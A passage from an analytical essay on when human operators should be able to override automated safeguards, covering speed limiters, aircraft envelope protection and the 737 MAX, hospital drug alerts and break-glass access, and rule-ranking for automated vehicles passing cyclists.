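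Thatcham was fairly lenient in counting errors, ignoring delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. It tested only three models, whose systems it says represent about a tenth of those in new cars. The results show that a car can meet the EU's accuracy threshold and still be wrong at a quarter of all speed-limit changes, but they do not establish an average for the market.

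The errors also varied in size. The Tesla's were usually 10 mph, and it had trouble with illuminated signs and with rural roads where its map was poor. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they were much larger. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5 and 100 mph. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the organisation's suggestion that cars should filter out such readings, which should be simple because each country uses a short list of limits.

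Thatcham wants regulators to test cars where the speed limit changes, and its chief engineer in this field, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the minimum accuracy should probably be 90 per cent. Of the three cars, only the BMW would have passed. Al-Ani also said that people switch speed assistance off because of its errors. This is plausible, but the tests measured the cars' accuracy, not the owners' behaviour. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, is introducing road tests of around 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

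### Why a limit that is too low matters more

If the car reads a speed limit as higher than it is, the driver is no worse off than she would be without speed assistance, unless she has come to rely on it. If the car reads the limit as lower than it is, the consequences depend on the type of assistance. For example, the car might pick up a 50 km/h sign from a slip road while she is legally driving at 130 km/h on a motorway. With a warning system, she hears an unnecessary alert for a few seconds. With an overridable limiter, she feels the car lose power and presses the pedal harder. With a fixed limiter, she cannot override the error. The Commission's rules allow a limiter to slow the car at up to 3 m/s², which would take it from 130 to 50 km/h in less than eight seconds while the traffic behind was still doing 130.

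A milder form of this problem already exists in cars that pass the detected speed limit to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front. Thatcham warns that a false reading can make such a car brake or accelerate sharply. The driver can take over, but a fixed limiter would remove that protection.

Better accuracy would help, but the improvement would have to be large. Suppose a future system is right at 99 per cent of changes, and a driver passes 20 changes a day. She would see a wrong limit about once every five days, or 73 times a year. If half of those were too low, the car would hold her below the legal limit about three times a month. Most of the errors might be small, such as showing 40 instead of 50, but the BMW's results show that a system that makes few errors can still make large ones. A regulator considering a fixed limit would therefore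 need a standard for the size of errors as well as their number.

Errors in detecting the limit also make overrides harder to interpret. An override shows only that the driver exceeded the limit the car detected, and if that limit was too low, she may have been driving legally. In the British trials, the researchers had mapped the area's limits themselves, so most overrides probably were speeding. But if an MG ZS detects five wrong limits on its owner's way to work and half of them are too low, she might have to override two or three times just to drive at the legal speed.

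The Commission requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with each function on or off, and the share during which drivers override the detected limit. National authorities had to pass on the totals in July 2024 and at least every six months for the following two years. These figures should be more representative than the trials because they come from ordinary owners. But they don't distinguish drivers who are speeding from those who are correcting a limit the car has misread, so the Commission would also need accuracy tests.

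### Reports of a stronger rule from 2030

In 2026 the *Daily Mail* reported that the EU wanted cars sold after 2030 to have satellite-enforced speed limits. InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites To Automatically Prevent Your Car From Speeding* repeated the claim but added that the EU had no official plan to require this. This second-hand report of an idea under consideration is weak evidence of what legislators will do.

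Satellite positioning is the least novel part of the idea, since many cars already use it to find their place on a map. Cutting engine power is not new either, because speed control is one of the four responses the law allows. Removing the override would be a much larger change, and InsideEVs does not report whether the idea includes that.

The version of the regulation dated 2 August 2026 still protects the driver's ability to exceed the prompted speed. That protection is in the regulation itself, not in the Commission's technical rules, so the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation before a fixed limit could become compulsory. The regulation also requires the Commission to report by 7 July 2027 on how well the new safety systems work, including the accuracy and error rate of speed assistance in real driving. The Commission must propose legislation "where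 appropriate", so it could propose a stronger limiter, a stricter accuracy test or no change.

Based on the evidence from Thatcham, the accuracy test should come before any requirement for stronger intervention. Otherwise, the requirement would apply to cars that can pass the present test while getting many speed limit changes wrong.

### Which version for which drivers

For most drivers, the evidence favours a limiter that turns on at the start of every journey and can be overridden by pressing the accelerator harder. In the trials it reduced speeding on most types of road, and the 2012 model predicts about four times the benefit of advice alone. The override also lets drivers correct for the car's errors. To require this version, the EU would have to withdraw the cheaper option of a flashing light and a sound.

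A driver who speeds only by mistake might do nearly as well with a warning as with a limiter, since she slows down once she knows the limit. But a regulator approving a new car can't tell who will drive it, and the same person may speed by mistake one day and on purpose another. The limiter is a minor inconvenience to a careful driver if it is accurate enough not to interrupt her several times on each journey.

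The case for staying with warnings is mainly political. Only about half of American drivers said they would accept a limiter, and the seat-belt interlock showed the risk of regulating ahead of public opinion. European regulators may have more room to require stronger intervention. In the British trials, 62 per cent of drivers approved of fitting limiters to all new vehicles, and 56 per cent approved of making everyone use them. However, these drivers were volunteers who had driven with the system for months, and their satisfaction fell before it rose.

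Employers can go further than regulators. A company that owns its vans can reward drivers for leaving the limiter on, or ask them to explain frequent overrides. Lai and colleagues suggest such incentives for fleets. In the trials, people driving for work overrode the limiter on fast roads more than private motorists did, which suggests that employers should look particularly at those roads.

Drivers who speed habitually and on purpose benefit least from a limiter they can override and are the strongest candidates for one that is hard to override. Some American legislatures have begun to extend the idea of court-ordered alcohol interlocks to speed limiters for people convicted of serious speeding.

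In the British trials, speeding returned as soon as the limiter went off, so a court should probably expect the device to protect the public while it is fitted and not to reform the driver. The order would therefore have to last for as long as the driver remains a danger. The trials can't show how well the limiter would work on drivers under a court order, because the participants were volunteers and the researchers had excluded some of the riskiest drivers. Drivers under a court order speed more, so the limiter could prevent more speeding, but they also have more reason to tamper with it or borrow another car.

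A conviction also doesn't make the car's reading of the speed limit more accurate. It may be fair to inconvenience a person who has repeatedly driven at twice the limit, but if the limiter slows her car to 50 on a motorway, it endangers her passengers and the people behind her, who have done nothing wrong. A court-ordered limiter still needs a way to handle false readings, such as a short override that the device records and the court can review.

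## Deciding whether to allow an override and in what form

An override prevents harm when the operator is right and causes harm when the operator is wrong. Whether allowing overrides prevents more harm than it causes depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the share of attempted overrides in which the operator is right. Let *S* be the harm when the safeguard wrongly blocks the operator, for example when a speed limiter holds back a driver with a bleeding passenger. Let *O* be the harm when the operator wrongly overrides the safeguard, for example when a driver who is merely late speeds past a school.

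A fixed limit does harm only when the operator is right, so its expected harm per attempt is *qS*. A free override, which costs the operator nothing to use, does harm only when the operator is wrong, so its expected harm is (1 − *q*)*O*. The fixed limit does less harm than the free override when *qS* < (1 − *q*)*O*, which simplifies to:

*q* < *O* / (*O* + *S*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators are right in one attempt out of ten, and that wrongly blocking someone does four times as much harm as wrongly giving way (*q* = 0.1, *S* = 4, *O* = 1). Because *q* is below the threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, the fixed limit does less harm than the free override. A screened override could do less harm than either. Suppose 90 per cent of the operators who are right complete the override, but only 30 per cent of those who are wrong do. The table shows the results for 100 attempts.

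| Arrangement | Right operators who don't get through (harm of 4 each) | Wrong operators who get through (harm of 1 each) | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Free override | 0 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Screened override | 1 | 27 | 0.31 |

The screened override has the lowest expected harm here because it deters far more of the operators who are wrong than of those who are right. If 40 per cent of the operators who are wrong used it, rather than 30 per cent, its expected harm would rise to 0.40, the same as for the fixed limit. Delay could also cancel the advantage. The table includes no harm from delay to the nine operators who are right and get through. If filling in a form or waiting for a supervisor caused each of them one unit of harm, the total would again be 0.40.

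The formula leaves out several things. It treats harm to a driver and harm to a pedestrian as interchangeable, although only the driver chose the risk. It gives no weight to rights, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment, which holds even if most patients who refuse are mistaken. It also assumes that people behave the same way whether or not they have an override. A limit without an override may make people plan ahead, as Rich's expectant father might, and people may use an override more often if it is easy to use. Finally, operators who rely on a safeguard for years may lose the skill they need when it fails.

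### Fixed and overridable limits in aircraft

Airliners have used both fixed and overridable limits for decades. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft within its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it remains controllable and structurally sound. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, flying too fast, pitching or banking too steeply, and overloading the structure.

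On Airbus aircraft these limits are fixed in normal operation. The pilot cannot pull more than 2.5 g (2.5 times normal gravity), although the structure has a safety margin up to about 3.8 g. On the Boeing 777, warnings sound and the controls become heavier near the limit, but the pilot can pull past it, according to Aviation Today (1999). The pilot can also press a protected switch to take direct control. Boeing's later 787 and 747-8 have similar "soft stops", according to Airways. In effect, Boeing allows an override but screens its use by requiring extra effort from the pilot.

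Ron Rogers flew the Airbus A320 and evaluated aircraft designs for the Air Line Pilots Association, an American union. He wanted Airbus to add an override, arguing that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to risk damaging the aircraft. Pilots who shared his view cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985, after engine trouble, and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew regained control in a recovery that subjected the aircraft to 5 g and tore off parts of the tail, and they landed safely in San Francisco.

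John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus A340 would not have got into that position, because its protections would have made it descend to maintain speed. He also thought the fixed limits helped pilots near the ground. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling, and the aircraft applies take-off thrust and pitches up to the best angle. Few airline pilots have experienced anything close to 2.5 g, even in training, so higher loads would be unfamiliar to most of them.

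Rogers proposed a switch on the stick that would allow another half g with each press, up to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that there were no data on which to base training.

Hitting a mountain and breaking up may each kill everyone on board, so *S* and *O* are roughly equal. The threshold is then one half, and a fixed limit does less harm only if pilots who try to exceed it are wrong more often than they are right. Lauber's argument implies that they would be. Rogers worried about emergencies that the designers had not foreseen, and Lauber conceded that some probably existed. The 747SP case doesn't settle the matter because, although its crew survived a pull of 5 g, they would not have needed it in an aircraft with envelope protection if Lauber was right.

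Accident statistics also don't settle whether pilots should be able to override envelope protection. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent in the latest generations of aircraft with this protection. But it names the Boeing 777 and 787 as examples of such aircraft, so the figure seems to cover both designs that allow an override and designs that don't. It supports envelope protection in general but doesn't compare the two designs.

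Pilots also differ from speeding drivers in that they share the danger with everyone on board. A pilot has almost no reason to exceed a structural limit except to save the aircraft, so most wrong overrides will be honest mistakes. A heavier control works well against those mistakes because the pilot can feel how close the limit is. It would do less to deter someone who already knew about the limit and didn't care.

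### When the safeguard acts on false data

Both designs depend on the aircraft's sensors. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators (ATSB), the flight computers were responding to false readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too high.

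The A330 had three units that supplied this angle. If one of the two main readings differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings without comparing them. On Flight 72, one unit produced a false spike, and a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. The true angle was about 2 degrees, and the second spike was about 50. The computers averaged the two main readings, got 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

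The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft's pitch did not respond for about 1.8 seconds. During the second dive, less than three minutes later, it did not respond to his inputs for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries. More than 60 passengers had been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

An override on the stick would probably have come too late to prevent most of the injuries, because the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The crew had another override that would have worked, which was to switch off the air data from the faulty unit in the two minutes before the first dive. But they received no message to do so, and they had no reason to suspect that the fault behind the confusing cockpit warnings could affect the flight controls.

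Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for switching off a unit with this fault. When the fault recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a dive. Airbus later rewrote the software to eliminate the 1.2-second period and to reject a sensor whose readings oscillated. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had affected an aircraft's path. The failure shows that pilots need a way to disconnect a faulty source of data, though it is too rare to show that the fixed limit was a bad choice overall.

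The failures on the Boeing 737 MAX were far more deadly, killing 346 people in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it to make the control column feel as heavy as the certification rules required. The FAA's review (2020) lists the design problems that contributed to the crashes. In both, false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS.

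The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch that moved the stabiliser electrically. But when they released the switch, MCAS reset, and if the false reading persisted, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the aircraft could be so far out of balance that the pilots couldn't correct it with the control column alone.

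After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later. In both crashes, the sensor failure that caused the stabiliser to move also set off other effects in the cockpit, and the FAA found that neither crew had been able to manage all of these problems effectively. Whoever was to blame, a procedure is a weak override if it depends on a quick diagnosis while the crew is handling several problems at once.

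The FAA therefore required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. MCAS now compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column. An alert that the sensors disagree is now standard. Before the crashes, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

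According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, pilots "will continue to have the ability to override MCAS at any time". Pilots could also override MCAS before the crashes, but they had to do so repeatedly because it could activate again within seconds.

These cases show a weakness in using a single value of *q*. An operator who fights a safeguard may usually be wrong when the sensors work, but will usually be right when they don't. Suppose that in the invented example, the sensors disagreed for five of the ten operators who were right and for none of the 90 who were wrong. A limit that allowed an override only when sensors disagreed would block the other five operators who were right, for an expected harm of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.31 for the screened override.

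Airbus aircraft already do something similar. Their protections remain available after any single failure, but the aircraft may lose some or all of them after several failures. It then moves from "normal law" to "alternate law", and the pilot has to keep the limits in mind (Airbus, 2023). Since 2020 Airbus has made more protections and alerts available in alternate law, which reduces this burden.

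This kind of arrangement depends on the system detecting its own faults. On Flight 72, the faulty unit marked its false angle readings as valid, so the aircraft was still in normal law when it first dived.

### A trial in two hospitals

Doctors order drugs through computer systems that can warn them about dangerous combinations. They ignore most of these warnings, partly because so many concern minor risks. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes what happened when researchers made one warning much harder to ignore.

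The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006 at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, while in the other group the computer blocked the order.

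A blocked clinician could proceed by phoning the pharmacist or by entering one specific reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians used that reason for only seven alerts in the trial.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 per cent of the 194 alerts in the blocked group and in 13.5 per cent of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

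The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board still ended the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

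If the blocked clinicians had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and caused four delays, or roughly 21 orders stopped for each delay. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the drug combination often causes serious bleeding. But several alerts could concern the same patient, so the block may have protected fewer than 85 people. The trial also doesn't provide an estimate of *q*, because it measured whether clinicians changed their orders, and some of those who reordered the drug may have been right.

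The monthly checks looked for harm from the alert, such as missed warfarin, but did not establish how many patients bled because a clinician had prescribed both drugs. Strom and Schinnar say that judging whether the alert did more good than harm would require a review of those patients' records. The board had reason to act on the delays it saw, but anyone who counts only the harm a safeguard causes will tend to favour weakening it.

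Strom later told HCPLive, a medical news site, that doctors should use such hard alerts "extremely judiciously". He gave prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman as an example of a suitable case. A doctor almost never has a good reason to insist on that prescription, so *q* in the formula is close to zero. The combination of warfarin and the antibiotic is different because some patients urgently need both.

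### Immediate access with later review

Hospitals use another kind of urgent exception for patients' records. A record system may normally open a file only to staff treating that patient. Suppose an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department, and a doctor who has never treated him needs to know his allergies. She declares an emergency, gives a reason and sees the file immediately. The system records her name, the time and what she opened, and a privacy officer later checks whether the access was justified. People often call this *break-glass* access, after the fire alarm behind a pane of glass.

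This arrangement works because wrongly refusing access can do more harm than wrongly granting it. A patient may die within minutes if the system refuses, whereas a privacy violation is serious, but the hospital knows who committed it and can discipline them. DJI's procedure for unlocking drones instead put the review before the override.

A hospital can punish a breach of privacy after a later review, but the person who read the file will still know what it says. For especially sensitive files, such as those of hospital employees, the system could also alert the privacy officer as soon as someone opens one. It should still open the file without waiting for the officer's answer.

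Reviewing overrides deters misuse only if somebody has time to do it. Suppose a hospital's list of which staff are treating which patients is out of date, so staff have to declare an emergency 400 times a week to do ordinary work, and the privacy officer can check 20 of those cases. If she picks them at random, a nurse who declares an emergency to look up his neighbour has a 95 per cent chance of escaping review. Hiring more reviewers would help, but correcting the list would help more, because most of the remaining cases would then be real emergencies.

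The same method is harder to use for private cars. A hospital has authority over its employees and can tell which one has logged in. A car may be unable to identify its driver, and a private driver has no employer to review her overrides. The method would suit company vans and court-ordered limiters better.

### Designing a screened override

The designer of a screened override has to decide how much effort it should take to use, how long it should last, whether the operator must give a reason or get a second person's consent, and what to record.

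Requiring effort to override a safeguard, such as a hard push on a pedal, mainly prevents accidental overrides, since people can push equally hard for good and bad reasons. Requiring more effort will deter people who care little about the result, and some of them may be right to override. A frightened person should be able to perform the action without instructions. If nearly everyone who meets the safeguard overrides it, either the safeguard is usually wrong or the action has become a habit, and making the action harder would help only with the habit.

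An override's **duration** should match the task. MCAS came back after five seconds, while the emergency was still happening. A safeguard that stays off until somebody remembers to turn it back on may be missing when the next operator needs it. An override should usually end when the situation does, for example when a car returns to the speed limit or a patient leaves the emergency department. Operators who repeat the same override several times within a few minutes probably need a longer one. An override that often remains active after the operator has finished the task is too long.

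Asking for a **reason** makes the operator stop and think, and it gives a reviewer something to check. The list of reasons must cover the common legitimate cases. In the Pennsylvania trial, the computer accepted only one reason, and clinicians with any other had to phone the pharmacist. A longer list might have prevented some of the delays, though it would have made the block easier to get around. An "other" option with a short explanation covers cases the designers didn't foresee. If most operators choose the first reason or type a single letter as their explanation, they are probably treating the question as an obstacle. The designer should then shorten the list, ask less often or drop the question.

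**A second person** can catch mistakes that the operator can't see, but only if he has his own information or expertise and enough time to judge the case. A pharmacist may know more than a junior doctor about a drug interaction. A second pilot could not have approved an override in the 1.8 seconds when the Qantas captain's stick had no effect. The second person must also be free to refuse, which is difficult for a trainee whose supervisor is asking. If he approves every request within seconds, he is only delaying the operator. If operators regularly wait for him while patients get worse, the system should let them proceed after a short time and have the decision reviewed later.

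The record should include both what the safeguard detected and what the operator did, so that a reviewer can estimate *q* for different situations and adjust the design. If operators are usually right in a certain situation, the designer should correct the safeguard or make it easier to override there. If they are usually wrong, the designer should make it harder to override.

Review fails if nobody acts on the records, or if operators become so afraid of an investigation that they stop using the override when they should. The override log won't reveal this second problem. It includes only people who used the override, so it omits the driver who obeyed a faulty limiter and the doctor who gave up on an order her patient needed. Reviewers must therefore look separately for people who were harmed after the operator obeyed the safeguard, as the researchers in Pennsylvania did every month.

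## Programming automated vehicles when traffic rules and other aims conflict

A driver who catches up with a slow cyclist can decide on the spot whether to cross a solid line. When software drives, there may be nobody at the controls to decide or to override the car, so engineers must decide in advance which considerations take priority. Their decision applies to every car that runs the software, so if one car is allowed to pass a cyclist with a gap of 80 centimetres, the whole fleet is.

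### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a way to write down such priorities. They developed it for the self-driving cars at their company, nuTonomy, though their published examples are simplified.

Censi and colleagues define a *rule* as a scoring function. It takes a possible course of events, including the movements of everyone nearby, and returns a number for how badly the car would break the rule. Zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, a crude rule would score 0 if the car stayed below the limit and 1 if it didn't, so a brief excess would count the same as a long one. They prefer to score the time above the limit, or to multiply that time by the largest excess.

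The function used to score speeding can change what the car does. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and the car can overtake a tractor at 55 km/h, which takes 10 seconds, or at 65 km/h, which takes 4. If the score is the time multiplied by the excess speed, the slower manoeuvre scores 10 × 10 = 100 and the faster one 4 × 20 = 80, so the faster one counts as the smaller violation. An engineer more worried about high speeds could square the excess. The scores would then be 1,000 and 1,600, and the slower manoeuvre would count as the smaller violation.

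A *rulebook* is a set of rules ranked by priority. The ranking may be partial, meaning that some rules have equal rank and others have no fixed order between them. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more seriously, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less seriously. When all the rules are ranked one after another, the software compares the paths on the top rule and moves down to the next only to break a tie.

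In one example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Censi and colleagues rank the rule against collisions above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. The engineers state this order explicitly, whereas in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule procedure the order depends on how distant each reason is from the action.

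An explicit ranking of rules can still be a bad one. In a variation on the example, the car will hit either the obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues show that if engineers rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse than those that someone else causes, the car will hit the obstacle. That is reasonable if the obstacle is a box. But the higher rule always prevails, so the same ranking would favour a severe collision that was someone else's fault over a minor one that was the car's. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might want this ranking, while a regulator worried about injuries would put a rule about harm at the top, such as one Censi and colleagues also suggest, which scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

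### The car behind the cyclist

In this example, an automated car catches up with a slow cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The opposite lane is empty far enough ahead for the car to pass. The car can wait until the road widens, pass closely within its own lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. The example assumes that the proper passing gap is 1.5 metres. All the numbers in the table are invented.

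| Path | Clearance (metres short of 1.5) | Line (seconds over it) | Progress (seconds lost) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pass closely | 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 4 | 6 | 46 |

If clearance ranks first, the line rule second and progress third, the software eliminates the close pass on clearance. Waiting and crossing tie with no clearance violation, so the software compares them on the line rule, and the car waits. If progress ranks second and the line rule third, the car crosses, because crossing loses only 6 seconds and waiting loses 60. The software rejects the close pass under both orders, because clearance ranks first in each and the other two paths satisfy it.

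The result is worse if the car puts staying within the line first, making progress second, and keeping clearance from the cyclist third. It then rules out crossing the line and chooses the close pass over waiting because passing saves 55 seconds. The line is there for safety, but giving it top priority here sends the car closer to the cyclist.

A *weighted sum* converts every violation into a common unit and adds them up. In the last column of the table, each second lost adds 1 penalty point, each second over the line adds 10 and each metre of missing clearance adds 50. The close pass scores 0.7 × 50 + 5 = 40 points, less than crossing the line (4 × 10 + 6 = 46) or waiting (60), so the car chooses the close pass.

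Engineers could fix this case by raising the penalty to 70 points per metre. The close pass would then total 54 points, and the car would cross the line instead. But if the car met a group of cyclists and needed 8 seconds over the line to pass them, with everything else unchanged, crossing would total 86 points and the close pass would again have the lowest total. The gap would be as dangerous as before, but the penalty for one of the alternatives would have risen. Only a very large weight would prevent this, and it would work almost like a ranking.

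Rankings are rigid in a different way. If the line rule outranks the progress rule, the car will wait ten minutes rather than cross, and if the order is reversed, it will cross to save a single second. Engineers can soften this by changing what a rule counts. Suppose the progress rule ranks higher but scores only delay beyond 30 seconds. If waiting for the cyclist to turn off would take 20 seconds, waiting and crossing both score zero on progress, so the line rule keeps the car in its lane. If it would take 60 seconds, waiting scores 30 and crossing scores zero, so the car crosses. Censi and colleagues also allow weighted sums among rules of equal rank, so a designer could trade comfort against journey time while ranking both below clearance.

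A strict prohibition rules out every path that violates it. If the software prohibits both close passes and line crossings, the car behind the cyclist waits. But a car that can't stop before an obstacle has no permissible path if its software prohibits both collisions and crossing the line, so its engineers need a further instruction for that case. Censi and colleagues therefore don't classify any path as impermissible. The car has to take the path with the least terrible outcome, even when every outcome is terrible. The drawback is that a rulebook contains no absolute bans, so a rule that must never give way to convenience has to rank above convenience.

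Someone still has to rank the rules. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car passes an obstacle, and lane-keeping and clearance are left unranked. Passing close to the obstacle and crossing the line are then incomparable, so developers must add a priority before the car can choose between them. Censi and colleagues think priorities should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate, with developers settling whatever remains open. Whether giving a cyclist space takes priority over not crossing a solid line affects people who never bought the car, so that decision should not be left to the developer.

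Censi and colleagues also suggest that cars could adapt to local driving by learning details such as the minimum gap from data. They argue that this is safe as long as safety rules stay at the top of the order. But if local drivers habitually pass cyclists at 80 centimetres, a car that learned its minimum gap from them could pass just as closely without breaking the clearance rule, even if that rule ranked first.

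### Which reasons experts put first

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists in automated vehicles how such cars should drive. The specialists, twelve from academia and six from industry, worked in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. The interviews began with open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The specialists then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had an important meeting. They predicted what would happen next and explained why.

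The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Six concern the law and society: regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, local norms, the environment and public acceptance. Four concern the drive: safety, efficiency, comfort and interaction with other road users. The remaining three concern the automation, which should monitor the road continuously, give drivers enough warning before handing back control, and not depend on their constant alertness.

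The same reason could support opposite actions. One expert thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because overtaking is risky, while another thought overtaking was safer because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. An engineer who ranks safety first therefore still has to decide how to score each action for safety.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. But only one said it *should* stay behind, and that person was the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. Several others thought it should overtake even if that meant crossing the lines. Some predicted the driver would lose patience and take over.

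Suryana and colleagues derive three principles from the interviews:

- Safety always has priority.
- If strict compliance with the law would obstruct legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should act pragmatically, provided that it remains fully safe.
- Compliance is the default, but the car may make limited departures when following a rule conflicts with a more important value.

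Applied to the invented example, these principles give roughly the order clearance, progress, line, and the car crosses.

The interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how they should rank. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, and none of the participants worked for a regulator. When discussing the video, the researchers asked for predictions, so only participants who volunteered an opinion said what the car should do. The priority given to safety is hard to dispute. Letting comfort or efficiency override a traffic rule is more doubtful, since almost every breach saves somebody time.

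The condition that the car remain fully safe is also harder to meet than it appears in the video. Road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see far enough ahead to overtake, so a lane that looks empty may have oncoming traffic. One British expert pointed out that UK law permits drivers to cross a solid line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. When the law includes an exception like this, the manufacturer doesn't have to decide when a car may break the rule.

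### Computing responsiveness to reasons

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, turns some of these reasons into formulas that a car could calculate as it drives. The formulas give the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker each a score from 0 to 1 for how well the car's behaviour fits their reasons.

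The driver's score measures impatience. It stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it equals e^(−0.2(*t* − 10)), where *t* is the following time in seconds, so it drops to 0.37 after 15 seconds and 0.14 after 20. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side of the road, and 0.82 when it is a metre over the centre line. The cyclist's score depends on how close the car is and how long it has been there.

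If any score falls below 0.7, the car looks for a new path. Its planner normally puts such a high penalty on forbidden areas that it treats them much like obstacles, but the penalty can then drop. When Suryana simulated the car without this arrangement, it followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the arrangement in place, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist, and reached the goal in 18 seconds.

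As Suryana acknowledges, the trigger detects a conflict but doesn't resolve it. The car overtook because the planner was allowed to treat the line as less important, and engineers would have to justify that permission separately. The result also depends on the threshold for impatience. If it had been 40 seconds instead of 10, the driver's score would have stayed at 1 throughout the 35-second trip. Suryana based the thresholds on research into how drivers and cyclists behave, which can show when drivers become impatient but not how patient they should be.

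The dissertation also includes the earlier weighted scoring of four paths around a cyclist, in which the path with the small gap scored best when all three parties had equal weight. Suryana describes that path as putting the driver's convenience first, with limited regard for the cyclist. A ranking that put clearance first would have excluded it, because paths with wider gaps were available.

The scoring includes a balance factor to discourage designers from neglecting anyone, but this factor depends only on the weights. Once the weights are set, it multiplies all four totals by the same number, so it can't change which path scores best unless that number is zero. It therefore doesn't protect the cyclist from a close pass, though it may help a designer notice lopsided weights.

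The calculation therefore leaves out the experts' priorities. The experts put safety above everything else, but in the weighted sum, the driver's time can outweigh the cyclist's comfort and safety. Suryana leaves combining the priorities with the weighted sum to future work. A rulebook could combine them by ranking the cyclist's safety first and using weights only among the less important reasons.

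Calculating scores also addresses only tracking, one of the two parts of meaningful human control. Suryana concludes from simulator experiments that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, a log may record that a driver braked, but not whether she understood what she was responsible for.

### Driving styles chosen by the user

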